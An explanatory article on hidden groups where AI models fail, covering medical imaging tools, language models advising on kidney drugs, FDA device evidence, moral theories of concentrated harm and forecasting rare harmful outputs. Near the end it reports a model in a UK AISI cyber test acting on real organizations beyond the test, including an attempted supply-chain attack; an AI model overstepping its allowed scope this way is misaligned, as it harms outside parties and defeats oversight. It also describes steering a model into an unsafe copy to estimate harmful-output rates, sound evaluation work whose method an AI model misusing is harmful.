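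That interval fits a group of about 24 patients with an old fracture but no new one, 7 of whom the tool correctly cleared. If so, the group made up about 6% of all patients without a new fracture but accounted for about a third of the false alarms. Specificity for everyone else was about 90%. In a hospital where a quarter of the patients without a new fracture had an old one, the tool's overall specificity would fall to about 75%.

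Sensitivity also depended on where the fracture was. The tool caught 95% of fractures in the neck of the thigh bone, but 82% of pelvic fractures and 58% of fractures in the socket of the hip joint. The last figure is probably based on only 12 patients. Most of the fractures it missed were of subtle types, as expected from the hip-fracture audit in Adelaide.

The researchers found the problem with old fractures because they were looking for hidden stratification and had chosen to check this feature, along with surgical metal and degenerative disease. A hospital can manage this problem fairly easily, because doctors can often recognize an old fracture from the image or the patient's history, and a further scan can correct a false alarm. Missing a collapsed lung in a patient without a chest drain was more dangerous, because nobody would then have a reason to look again.

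### A model that held up in every subgroup tested

The clearest counter-example is the commercial model for detecting collapsed lung that Seah and colleagues tested on 2,557 chest X-rays labelled by three specialist chest radiologists. The team looked separately at patients without a chest drain, without fractures, without air trapped under the skin, and X-rayed lying down or half upright. They did this for both ordinary collapsed lung and *tension* pneumothorax, a form that pushes the organs in the chest to one side.

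In all eight comparisons, the results ruled out a fall in AUC of more than 0.05. For an ordinary collapsed lung, the AUC was slightly higher in patients without a drain (0.986) than overall (0.981), which would be very unlikely if the model relied on drains.

The vendor, Annalise.ai, paid for the study, and nine of the 11 authors were employed by the company or seconded to it. The result has some credibility because one of the other two was Oakden-Rayner, whose work had exposed the drain problem.

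The test was also fairly lenient. A fall of 0.05 would more than triple the share of sick-healthy patient pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order, from 1.9% to 6.9%. The observed falls were at most 0.013, although the confidence interval for patients lying down or half upright extends to 0.030. The team also compared each subgroup with the whole test set, including that subgroup, which makes any difference look smaller. There were only 49 cases of tension pneumothorax, 19 of them in patients who weren't upright.

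A high AUC also doesn't guarantee that the alert threshold suits every group, as the Stanford test of the hip-fracture model showed. The study by Seah and colleagues is therefore strong evidence that the model it tested doesn't depend on drains, but weaker evidence that the model works equally well for all four groups at the threshold hospitals use.

### Where guidelines are silent

A scan can usually show whether a bone is broken, but for some medical decisions nobody can be certain of the right answer. It is then unclear whether a model is failing a group with a high "error rate". The November 2026 study by Yeh and colleagues shows how much this uncertainty can matter.

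In one test, four language models each reviewed the cases of 100 fictional patients with chronic kidney disease three times. The models had to identify any kidney-protecting drugs that a patient should have been taking but wasn't. At least one drug was missing in 75 cases, and none was missing in the other 25.

All four models detected 97% to 100% of missing SGLT2 inhibitors and finerenone, two newer types of drug. This mostly shows that the models can follow instructions, because the prompt stated the eligibility rules for both.

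The third type was RAS inhibitors, blood-pressure drugs that also protect the kidneys. The international guideline, KDIGO, recommends starting them in certain patients whose filtration rate, a measure of kidney function, is at least 15. It neither recommends nor discourages starting them below 15. For the study, Yeh and colleagues extended the recommendation to patients below 15 who had no recorded reason to avoid the drug, but they didn't tell the models about this rule.

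| Missing RAS inhibitors that each model detected | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtration rate of 15 or more (15 cases) | 15 | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| Below 15, not on dialysis (11 cases) | 11 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| Below 15, on dialysis (9 cases) | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All cases below 15 | 85% | 55% | 10% | 10% |

Two models do almost perfectly on most patients but fail on 90% of those with the weakest kidneys, which looks like a typical hidden group. Yeh and colleagues don't call these results errors, because the rule was their own and no guideline supports it.

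The models also gave a reason in all 48 cases where they didn't recommend the drug, which suggests that they hadn't overlooked it. GPT-5.4 and Grok withheld it only from patients on dialysis, on the grounds that slowing kidney decline is no longer a clear reason to start it. Yeh and colleagues consider this defensible, and note that two major trials cited in support of their own rule excluded dialysis patients. Gemini and DeepSeek also withheld the drug from most of the other patients below 15, citing dangers such as high potassium or sudden kidney injury. The researchers say neither policy is clearly wrong.

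Without the 20 disputed cases, every model detected at least 96.5% of the missing drugs. The same model answers can therefore show a severe failure or almost none, depending on who wrote the answer key. A hospital should check that the answer key is correct before acting on a group with a high error rate.

An answer with a plausible explanation can also be wrong. In two dialysis cases, DeepSeek attributed to KDIGO a recommendation that the guideline doesn't contain. Across all 100 cases, the researchers found factual errors about drugs in 18 of DeepSeek's responses, 9 of Grok's, 2 of Gemini's and none of GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.4 also drafted the scores, which a kidney specialist then reviewed, so the finding that it made no errors needs confirmation. Grok followed the study's rule far more often than Gemini but made more factual errors, so following the rule was a poor indicator of accuracy.

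The disagreement still matters to a hospital choosing a model, because patients with very weak kidneys would get different advice depending on which model it chose. Some would get different advice if the same model were run again. DeepSeek identified the same missing drugs in all three runs in only 60% of cases, and even Grok, the most consistent, did so in 89%.

The test was limited because its fictional records were complete and consistent, unlike many real ones, and because one specialist devised the rule, wrote the answer key and did most of the scoring.

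### Testing before release

These cases don't show how common hidden clusters of errors are. Researchers choose which models to test and which groups to compare, often because they already suspect a problem. A less selective approach is to look at every AI device that regulators have allowed onto the market.

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) covers all the AI medical devices that the FDA had authorized by 5 December 2025.

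| Evidence | Devices |
|---|---|
| Authorized by the FDA | 1,357 |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 |
| Linked to a published, peer-reviewed paper | 12 |
| Tested on outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission | 3 |

Only nine of the 34 trials reported results for any subgroup, and only three of those looked at race or ethnicity. Many also excluded groups of patients. Five of the 12 heart device trials, for instance, left out pregnant women.

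The true number of tested devices is probably higher. The team found trials mainly through links on the FDA's pages, so they may have missed later studies by other researchers and private ones by manufacturers. They also didn't compare these devices with ones that don't use AI, which may be no better tested. Even if they missed many trials, most devices would still lack one that measured benefit to patients.

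Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, under which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The manufacturer doesn't have to run a new clinical trial. If nobody tested the older product on some group of patients, the newer one can reach the market without being tested on them either.

The tests that manufacturers report are usually too small to reveal errors concentrated in a rare group. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices that the FDA cleared between 1995 and 2023. Manufacturers reported the demographic make-up of test patients for only 31 of these devices, and an assessment of bias for 60. They gave a sample size for 323 devices, with a median of 300. A test of that size would include about three members of a group that makes up 1% of patients.

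Abulibdeh and colleagues propose studies of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance and trials of at least 2,000 afterwards, with subgroup analyses planned in advance. Studies this large would provide much better evidence of overall benefit. But if a group makes up 1% of patients, the earlier studies would include only about five of its members and the later trials about 20, well short of the 60 that a hospital needs to show an error rate below 5%.

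### What recalls can and can't show

Lee, Kramer and colleagues, in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), found that 60 of 950 AI devices (6.3%) had been recalled, with 182 recalls in all. Manufacturers attributed 109 of these to diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for 510(k) devices in general, so testing before release had evidently missed faults that soon appeared in ordinary use.

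Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, which suggests more testing would help. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and colleagues, 2026) is a later study with less clear results. It covered 903 devices, of which 43 were recalled, with a median of 458 days between authorization and recall. Devices with no information about clinical studies had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with published studies, but the plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, which is compatible with no difference. Ren and colleagues still conclude that missing information was associated with more recalls.

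Neither study can show how common hidden groups are. A recall usually starts when someone notices a pattern, and errors in a hidden group may look like unrelated mistakes for years. The records also omit which patients a fault affected. Lee and colleagues sorted recalls into diagnostic errors, loss or delay of function, physical hazards, biochemical hazards and changes after marketing, so a model that missed collapsed lungs in patients without chest drains would be in the same category as one that gave wrong measurements for every patient.

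A manufacturer might also repair a hidden failure with a software update, which Lee and colleagues counted only if the manufacturer labelled it a recall. Many devices are too new for slow-developing problems to have appeared. The 6.3% is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of devices with a hidden group, because it includes recalls for physical hazards unrelated to accuracy and leaves out every failure that nobody has noticed.

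## Whether harm is worse when it falls on one hidden group

Suppose a hospital can choose between two models that each misdiagnose 1,390 of 100,000 patients. The *even model* misdiagnoses 1.39% of every kind of patient, including about 14 of the 1,000 in the hidden group. The *concentrated model*, from the running example, misdiagnoses 400 patients in that group and 990 others. If every error does the same harm, the two models do the same total harm. Many people would still call the concentrated model worse, partly for practical reasons and partly because it seems unfair.

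### Failed three times running

A wrong diagnosis often does less damage if a later test corrects it. Suppose every patient takes the test three times, a year apart. The table shows how many of the 100,000 would get a wrong diagnosis all three times.

| | Errors are independent from one test to the next | The model fails the same patients every time |
|---|---|---|
| Even model | 0.3 | 1,390 |
| Concentrated model | 64 | 1,390 (400 in the group) |

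If errors are independent, a patient tested with the even model has a 0.0139³ chance of three wrong results in a row, or about 1 in 370,000. A member of the hidden group tested with the concentrated model has a 0.4³ chance, or 6.4%, which is about 24,000 times as high. After three tests, nearly everyone tested with the even model would have at least one correct result, but the concentrated model would leave 64 members of the hidden group with three wrong results.

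In the right-hand column, repeat tests correct no errors, whichever model the hospital uses. Whether errors persist therefore matters most. Errors concentrated in a hidden group are a warning sign because its members often share a feature, such as a deformed hip, that will still be there at the next scan.

Both models make about 4,170 errors over the three rounds. If errors are independent, the even model's errors affect about 4,110 different people and the concentrated model's affect about 3,720. Under the concentrated model, fewer people experience an error, but more people experience several. This is worse for a growing tumour, because a third missed chance to treat it probably does more harm than the first.

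Concentration also has a practical advantage. Somebody may spot the pattern and send the group to doctors, which would cut the concentrated model's errors to 1,090. Sending any group to doctors would not reduce the even model's errors, because that model does better than the doctors on everyone.

We can check whether any moral difference remains by assuming that each patient takes the test once, that every error is equally harmful, and that nobody can find the group.

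### Moral theories and equal totals

According to *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, the economist John Harsanyi held that a moral preference is one a person would have if they were equally likely to end up in anyone's place. Someone equally likely to be any of the 100,000 patients has a 1.39% chance of a wrong diagnosis with either model, and so has no reason to prefer one. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* quotes his conclusion that a rational person choosing this way would rank societies by their members' average *utility*, a measure of how good an outcome is for someone. The philosopher Brian Barry objected that nobody had given an adequate reason to treat a self-interested choice made in ignorance as a moral judgement.

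John Rawls also imagined people choosing without knowing their own place in society, but thought they would refuse to gamble on the average. In Rawls's 1971 book *A Theory of Justice*, they choose principles under which inequalities must benefit the worst-off. Rawls had a society's basic institutions in mind, and Derek Parfit's *priority view* is easier to apply to a hospital. It gives extra weight to a benefit when the person receiving it is worse off in absolute terms, as Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, explain. (It gives no support to levelling down, which benefits nobody.)

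But priority for the worst-off gives no reason to prefer the even model here. Each model gives 1,390 people a wrong diagnosis and 98,610 a right one, so both leave the same number of people equally badly off. Priority matters when the same person suffers several errors. Suppose a healthy life scores 10, each error lowers the score by 3, and the moral value of a life is the square root of its score. Three errors then reduce total moral value by 1.55 units if they fall on three different people and by 2.16 units, about 40% more, if they all fall on one.

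Other philosophers doubt that harms to different people add up at all. Taurek (1977) pointed out in *Should the numbers count?* that many people's mild headaches never amount to a migraine for anyone. His best-known case, described in *Taurek, numbers and probabilities* (2006), involves a drug that can save either one man, David, who needs all of it, or five people who each need a fifth. Readers usually take Taurek to recommend giving everyone an equal chance, for example by tossing a coin, but Lang and Lawlor (2016) argue in *Numbers Scepticism, Equal Chances and Pluralism* that he defends something weaker.

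A follower of Taurek would not accept that the model should replace the doctors just because it prevents 1,910 errors and causes 300. Few philosophers agree with Taurek. Even many who reject judging acts only by their outcomes think one ought to save five people rather than one, according to *Don't Count on Taurek* (2014).

T. M. Scanlon's *contractualism* is more moderate. It holds that an act is right if it follows from a principle that no individual could reasonably reject, and people may object only on their own behalf. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) retells Scanlon's example of Jones, who is lying in a television transmitter room and suffering painful electric shocks. The only way to save him is to interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Millions of viewers would be upset, but none has a complaint nearly as strong as Jones's, so contractualism requires interrupting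 the match.

Rüger (2018) notes in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that when complaints are equally strong, the number of people who have them still decides the matter. If a wrong diagnosis is equally bad for everybody, Scanlon's original view therefore favours the concentrated model, which makes 1,390 errors, over the doctors, who make 3,000. If errors in the group are fatal and errors elsewhere mean only a needless scan, the view favours the doctors, because they cause 100 deaths instead of 400 and, on this view, no number of scans can outweigh a death.

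None of these views ranks one model above another when their totals are equal, but the two models distribute the chances of error differently. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve describe a view on which an unequal outcome is less unfair if those who lost out had a fair chance of doing better. The even model gives everyone the same chance, while the concentrated model is 40 times as likely to fail a member of the group as anyone else. On a rival view, equal chances matter only because they prevent favouritism. A hospital that can't tell who is in the group isn't favouring anyone, so on that view it has no fairness reason to prefer the even model.

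Steuwer gives another reason to care about chances, by distinguishing *luckless* victims, who could have escaped, from *doomed* ones, whose fate was settled before anyone acted. The illustration is a story about an Allied air base in the Second World War, where pilots had a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. Commanders could have sent half of the planes with more bombs and too little fuel to return, and spared the other half. That would have doubled the survival rate, but they refused. (Anatol Rapoport, who told the story, couldn't vouch for it.)

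Patients whose anatomy or disease the model always misreads are doomed in this sense. If the 40% comes instead from chance differences between scans, such as the patient's position, the victims are closer to luckless, although their odds were much worse than other people's. Steuwer's reason for objecting to the concentrated model is therefore strongest when repeat tests wouldn't help.

Fairness of chances can decide between two options with equal total errors. The doctors make 1,610 more errors, so fairness would have to matter a great deal to justify keeping them.

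### A risk every patient might accept

The choice between the concentrated model and the doctors has divided contractualists more deeply, because they disagree about when to assess people's complaints. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, looks at each person's prospects before the decision. In Frick's main example, as Rüger sets it out, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines:

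- Vaccine 1 saves every child but paralyses one of their legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death.
- Vaccine 3 keeps 999,000 children in full health but does nothing for 1,000 identified children with a particular genotype.

About 1,000 children die with either vaccine 2 or vaccine 3, but Frick prefers vaccine 2 to vaccine 1, and vaccine 1 to vaccine 3. The argument starts with one child, Ann. If full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, then vaccine 2 has an expected value of 9.99 and vaccine 1 a value of 8. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose vaccine 2. The same is true of every other child, so whoever chooses vaccine 2 can tell each family that it was the best choice for their child.

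Frick also considers a version in which the vaccine fails for a hidden group, children with a certain genotype, and a test to find them would be very expensive. Frick would still give the vaccine, because it is very likely to benefit each child and there are justifiable limits on what anyone must spend to learn more.

A hospital could defend the concentrated model in the same way. Given what is known beforehand, the model cuts every patient's risk from 3% to 1.39%, so no patient has a complaint against it. Scanlon originally judged complaints by outcomes but has since changed his position, and he credits Frick's work for the change.

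But Frick's answer reverses if the hospital learns who is in the group and still has to use one method for everyone. Each member can then complain that the model adds 30 percentage points to their risk, while everyone else can complain that the doctors add about 1.9 points to theirs. Because Frick doesn't allow the smaller complaints to be added together, the hospital would have to keep the doctors and accept 1,610 more errors. Frick does let other moral principles override this result when the loss of life would be much greater. *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (John 2014) discusses a similar conflict in public health between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk.

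Rüger doesn't believe that knowing people's names can matter so much. In Rüger's counterexample, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of heavy glass and one of ordinary glass. The villain forces a bystander to choose between having the person in the ordinary box killed and having shots fired at the other 25, which would leave the people inside with a minor but permanent disfigurement. If the bystander can see who is in the ordinary box, Frick would protect that person.

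Suppose instead that the boxes are opaque, so nobody knows who is where. If disfigurement is rated 9.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, each hostage's expected value is 9.62 if the villain kills the person in the ordinary box and 9.52 if he doesn't. Frick would have to allow the killing, although the harms are the same as before. With 20 hostages, Frick would have to forbid it, even though the number of other hostages doesn't change what any one of them suffers. Contractualists reject adding up harms precisely to avoid this sort of result.

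Whether every patient faces the same risk also depends on how we describe them. In *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, a doctor, Penelope, has one dose of a drug and two patients, Alice and Belinda. She plans to give it to whoever arrives first. She knows that a Ms Smith has arrived and a Ms Jones is late, but not which of them is Alice. Alice and Belinda each have an even chance of getting the drug, but Ms Smith is certain to get it and Ms Jones is certain not to, even though they are the same two people.

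Likewise, the same person may be both "patient 5,000 on the hospital's list", with a 1.39% risk, and "the oldest member of the hidden group", with a 40% risk. The model fails if a policy must improve everyone's prospects under every way of describing them. The paper shows that if improving their prospects under one description is enough, the requirement almost always amounts to adding up expected benefits, as Harsanyi did.

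### Deciding as if fully informed

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reject *ex ante Pareto*, the principle behind Frick's argument, which tells people to choose an option if it has the highest expected utility for everyone. They imagine a stranger, Teresa, who can give one of two medicines to two children, Adam and Bill, who would otherwise go blind. The first leaves both children considerably impaired, with a utility of 0.8 each. The second leaves one child, determined by chance, with perfect sight (1) and the other severely impaired (0.65).

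Each child's expected utility is 0.825 with the second medicine, so a guardian for either child would choose it. But Teresa gives extra weight to whoever is worse off, and if she knew which child would lose out, she would choose the first medicine, whether that child was Adam or Bill. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose the first medicine even before she knows. Under their *principle of full information*, someone who knows they would rightly rank two options the same way in every possible state of the world should rank them that way already.

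Giving up ex ante Pareto and keeping it both have drawbacks. Harsanyi proved that anyone who accepts the principle and ranks options by their expected value for society must give each person's utility a fixed weight, however badly off that person is, and so cannot give priority to the worst-off.

In the hospital's case, full information includes exactly whom each method will misdiagnose, as well as who faces the 40% risk. The model will misdiagnose 1,390 people and the doctors 3,000. If all errors are equally bad, the worst-off are no worse off with the model, and there are fewer of them. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's principle then supports the model, as Frick's does.

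They disagree when some errors are worse than others. In the version of the example with 5,000 sick patients, the model misses 440 cases and raises 950 false alarms, while the doctors miss 300 and raise 2,700. Suppose a missed case is ten times as bad for a patient as a false alarm.

| Total harm, measured in false alarms | Model | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| From each patient's own point of view | 5,350 | 5,700 |
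| With 50% extra weight on missed cases | 7,550 | 7,200 |

Patients who know only the averages would all choose the model. Someone who gives missed cases more than 25% extra weight, because they leave people worst off, would choose the doctors regardless of who the 440 were. In this case, Frick would adopt the model, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve would keep the doctors.

Their best reply to Frick is that the patients agree only because they are ignorant. Steuwer has a similar example, in which a doctor must give the same treatment to two unconscious patients with different diseases, without knowing who has which. The doctor could reason that the treatment is a fair gamble for each patient, but knows that it will help one and harm the other, and so shouldn't pretend that their interests coincide. Mongin (2017) argues more generally that unanimity has no moral standing when people agree for different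 reasons.

Frick's best reply is that a hospital rarely knows as much as Teresa, who is certain that one child will end up severely impaired. Before anyone has found the hidden group, the hospital may know that the model misses 440 cases but not whether most are mild or deadly. Full information might favour the model if most are mild and the doctors if most are deadly. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that their argument has no force when the best choice varies in this way. Their argument becomes much stronger once somebody has shown what kind of patient the model fails, even if staff can't recognize those patients.

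The answer may also depend on who is deciding. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve concede that someone whom patients have asked to act in their expected interest may have good reason to do what the patients prefer. But public officials also have a duty to the worst-off. In 2009, for example, a US expert panel recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties because it judged that the costs slightly outweighed the benefits for each woman. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think the panel should not have treated this judgment as decisive, because screening would have prevented some early deaths. A doctor could therefore be right to offer a patient the model while a regulator is right to demand a better one.

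Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* proposes a compromise that counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they face. A hospital that followed it would still have to decide how much weight to give each.

### Disadvantage, disclosure and the cost of looking

If members of the hidden group are already badly off, the concentrated model is worse on the priority view than an even one with the same total. Suppose their lives score 5 before the test and everyone else's score 10. By the square-root measure, an error that lowers the score by 3 is about 1.6 times as bad for a member of the group, so the concentrated model does about 16% more harm than the even one. It still does less harm than the doctors, because an error would have to be about 6.4 times as bad for a member of the group before the two were equal. To conclude that the model does more harm than the doctors, someone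 would need to give the worst-off much more priority or show that the group's errors are more severe. They may well be more severe if its members find it harder to get a second opinion.

Telling patients about the risk lets them choose, but nobody can tell them whether they belong to the hidden group, which is what they most need to know. If a patient cares only about their own diagnosis, learning that the model errs on 40% of that group shouldn't change their mind, because the overall error rate of 1.39% already includes the chance that they belong to it.

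Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve doubt that respecting people's autonomy requires deferring to such poorly informed preferences. They add that Teresa owns the medicines, so she isn't overriding any choice that is Adam's or Bill's to make. The point about ownership doesn't apply in a hospital, where patients normally have a right to refuse a test. So actual consent from a patient who could have asked for a doctor counts for more than a guess that everyone would have agreed.

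Disclosure can also reduce the harm. Some patients know of something the hospital doesn't, such as a family history of a rare disease, and would ask for a doctor. If half of the group did so, its errors would fall from 400 to 250. Others might seek a second opinion when their symptoms continued. The hospital would still have to decide what it owes the people it fails. According to *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, a view like Frick's can't justify the conclusion that victims of an acceptable risk should receive reasonable compensation.

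If the hospital could identify the group cheaply, both sides would want it to do so. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say that Teresa couldn't justify her choice to the losing child if she could easily have found out who it would be. Frick's defence of the vaccine in the hidden-genotype case also depends on the test being too expensive for anyone to be expected to run it.

Suppose a test can show whether a patient belongs to the group. If the hospital tested all 100,000 patients and sent those in the group to doctors, it would prevent 300 errors, or one for every 333 tests. At $1 a test, preventing an error costs $333, which is a low price for avoiding almost any misdiagnosis. At $100 a test, it costs about $33,000, which might be reasonable for a missed aggressive cancer but not for a needless scan. If the test is cheap enough, the hospital should prefer the concentrated model to the even one, because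 the hospital would end up with 1,090 errors instead of 1,390.

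## Rare catastrophic failures of general models

A missed diagnosis harms one patient, and a doctor can sometimes correct it at the next visit. A general model, such as the ones behind chatbots and coding assistants, handles requests on almost any subject and can also run programs or send messages on its own. One failure could therefore harm many people who never used the model. For these models, the hidden group is a rare kind of query or situation in which the model behaves much worse than usual.

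In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, came across a failure of this kind. It asked Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left the internet connected on purpose, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In nine of the 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organizations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempted supply-chain attack, in which malicious code is planted in software that other people rely on. Very few users run a model under these conditions, so a failure rate of 21% there would hardly change an average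 over all users.

### A million queries at one in a million

Suppose a model answers a million queries, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. On average there will be one disaster. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or 63%. A test that measured the share of safe answers would give the model a score of 99.9999%.

| Chance of failure per query | Expected failures in a million queries | Chance of at least one | Expected failures in a billion queries | Chance of at least one |
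|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 | 63% | 1,000 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1% | 10 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.001 | 0.1% | 1 | 63% |

The case for a veto starts from the expected loss:

expected loss = number of uses × chance of failure per use × harm per failure

If each query is worth $1 to the person who asks it and a disaster costs $1 billion, the million queries bring $1 million in benefits and an expected loss of $1 billion. Releasing the model pays only if the chance of disaster per query is below one in a billion. By the rule of three, a developer would need about three billion test queries without a failure to show that. Average performance gives almost no information about a chance that small, so a developer could double the value of every answer and still not know whether the model does more good than harm.

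When nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe, a veto forbids the developer to release the model, however useful it is, until there is good evidence that the probability is below a set limit. If the probability were known, the developer could compare the benefit with the loss instead.

A rule this strict is easiest to defend when the harm is irreversible. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, but withdrawing a model would not eliminate a virus that someone had already built with its help. Monitoring also helps little if the first failure anyone notices is the catastrophe. Delaying deployment does harm too, and that harm is permanent for anyone who dies waiting for a better treatment, but it is limited, while the harm from the worst failures may not be.

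### Extrapolating from the worst test queries

Developers may not need three billion tests, because they can learn how likely a query is to go wrong, not just whether it went wrong once. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can get a harmless answer 9,999 times and a harmful one the next time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a query produces a specified bad output its *elicitation probability*. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, a tester who asks the query once will almost certainly miss the bad output, but would almost certainly see it at least once in 10,000 tries.

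Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast how high the highest will be when the model receives far more queries than the test contained. Their *Gumbel-tail method* has five steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each test query.
2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*). The score rises with *p* and spreads out the very small probabilities.
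3. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one note *S*(ψ), the share of test queries that score at least as high. Fit the straight line ln *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b* through these ten points.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one query in *n* would reach, where *n* is the number of queries expected after release. This score is −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*.
5. Convert that score back into a probability, *p* = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

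The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns. In the Gumbel pattern, the points in step 3 lie close to a line.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries and finds that the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 10^−6, and the top 0.1% of at least 10^−4. On the fitted line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries then shrinks the exponent by a third, from 10^−6 to 10^−4 to 10^−2.67 and so on.

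| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability to expect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |

Asking each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have produced no bad output. But a release with 100,000 queries is forecast to include at least one query that produces a bad output about once in every 60 attempts.

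To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts based on 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared them with the true highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and the versions of those models before safety training. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that extrapolated from the typical query was too low 72% of the time. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous mistake because it gives developers false confidence.

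The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A developer could use such forecasts to decide which dangers to work on first, but would need a very wide margin to show that a model is below a limit.

### Sampling from an unsafe copy

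Jones and colleagues mostly measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, or of a revealing keyword in it, because calculating that took little compute. But a model can give the same dangerous help in many other words. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance of any harmful answer to a query, using another model to classify answers as harmful.

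They first showed how much a tester can miss by checking only one answer to each request. They gave five openly available models 313 plainly worded harmful requests, such as one for an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. For each request, they examined each model's single most likely answer and then 10,000 random answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
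|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With this many answers, a very small error rate in the judge could distort the result. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag 63% of the requests for that reason alone. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that this didn't happen. Only 17.9% of its requests had a flagged answer, so the judge's false-alarm rate on that model's answers can't have been much above one in 50,000. Unless the judge was much less reliable on the other models, most of Llama-3.1-8B's rise from 1.6% to 74% is real. (Many of these requests concern ordinary crime, so the figures are not rates of catastrophe.)

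Generating 10,000 answers to every query is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling, the technique a hospital could use to correct for testing too many members of a known group. They make an unsafe copy of the model that gives harmful answers often, collect answers from the copy, and weight each one by how much less likely the original was to give it:

estimated risk = (1/*k*) × sum over answers *i* of [*p*(*xᵢ* | *c*) / *q*(*xᵢ* | *c*)] × *h*(*xᵢ*)

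*c* is the query, and *x₁* to *xₖ* are the copy's *k* answers. *p* is the probability that the original model gives an answer, and *q* is the probability that the copy does. *h* is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't.

Suppose the copy gives harmful answers half the time, and each of those answers is 5,000 times as likely to come from the copy as from the original. Of 500 answers from the copy, about 250 are harmful, and each counts as 1/5,000. The estimated risk is 250 × (1/5,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. If the developer had collected 500 answers from the original model instead, it would have had a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

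To build the copy, Angell and colleagues record the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples and take the difference between the two averages. Adding this difference to the model's activity as it writes makes harmful answers more likely. The copy must also stay close to the original, or a few answers with very large weights will dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the copy's word choices with the original's, or let the copy write only the opening of an answer and the original write the rest. The resulting estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

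The method can still underestimate the risk if the original has a way of being harmful that the copy almost never shows, because a sample of a few hundred answers will usually leave it out. Rewording a query, even with no attempt to trick the model, could also change the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. An estimate for one query is therefore a poor guide to what will happen when thousands of people ask for the same thing in their own words. Angell and colleagues, like Jones and colleagues, use extreme value theory to extend their estimates to queries they haven't tested.

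### Estimating rare failures from outside

Outside auditors usually can't see a model's internal probabilities or make an unsafe copy of it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that needs only the model's answers. It treats a very rare failure as the last of several steps, each fairly common among cases that reached the previous one.

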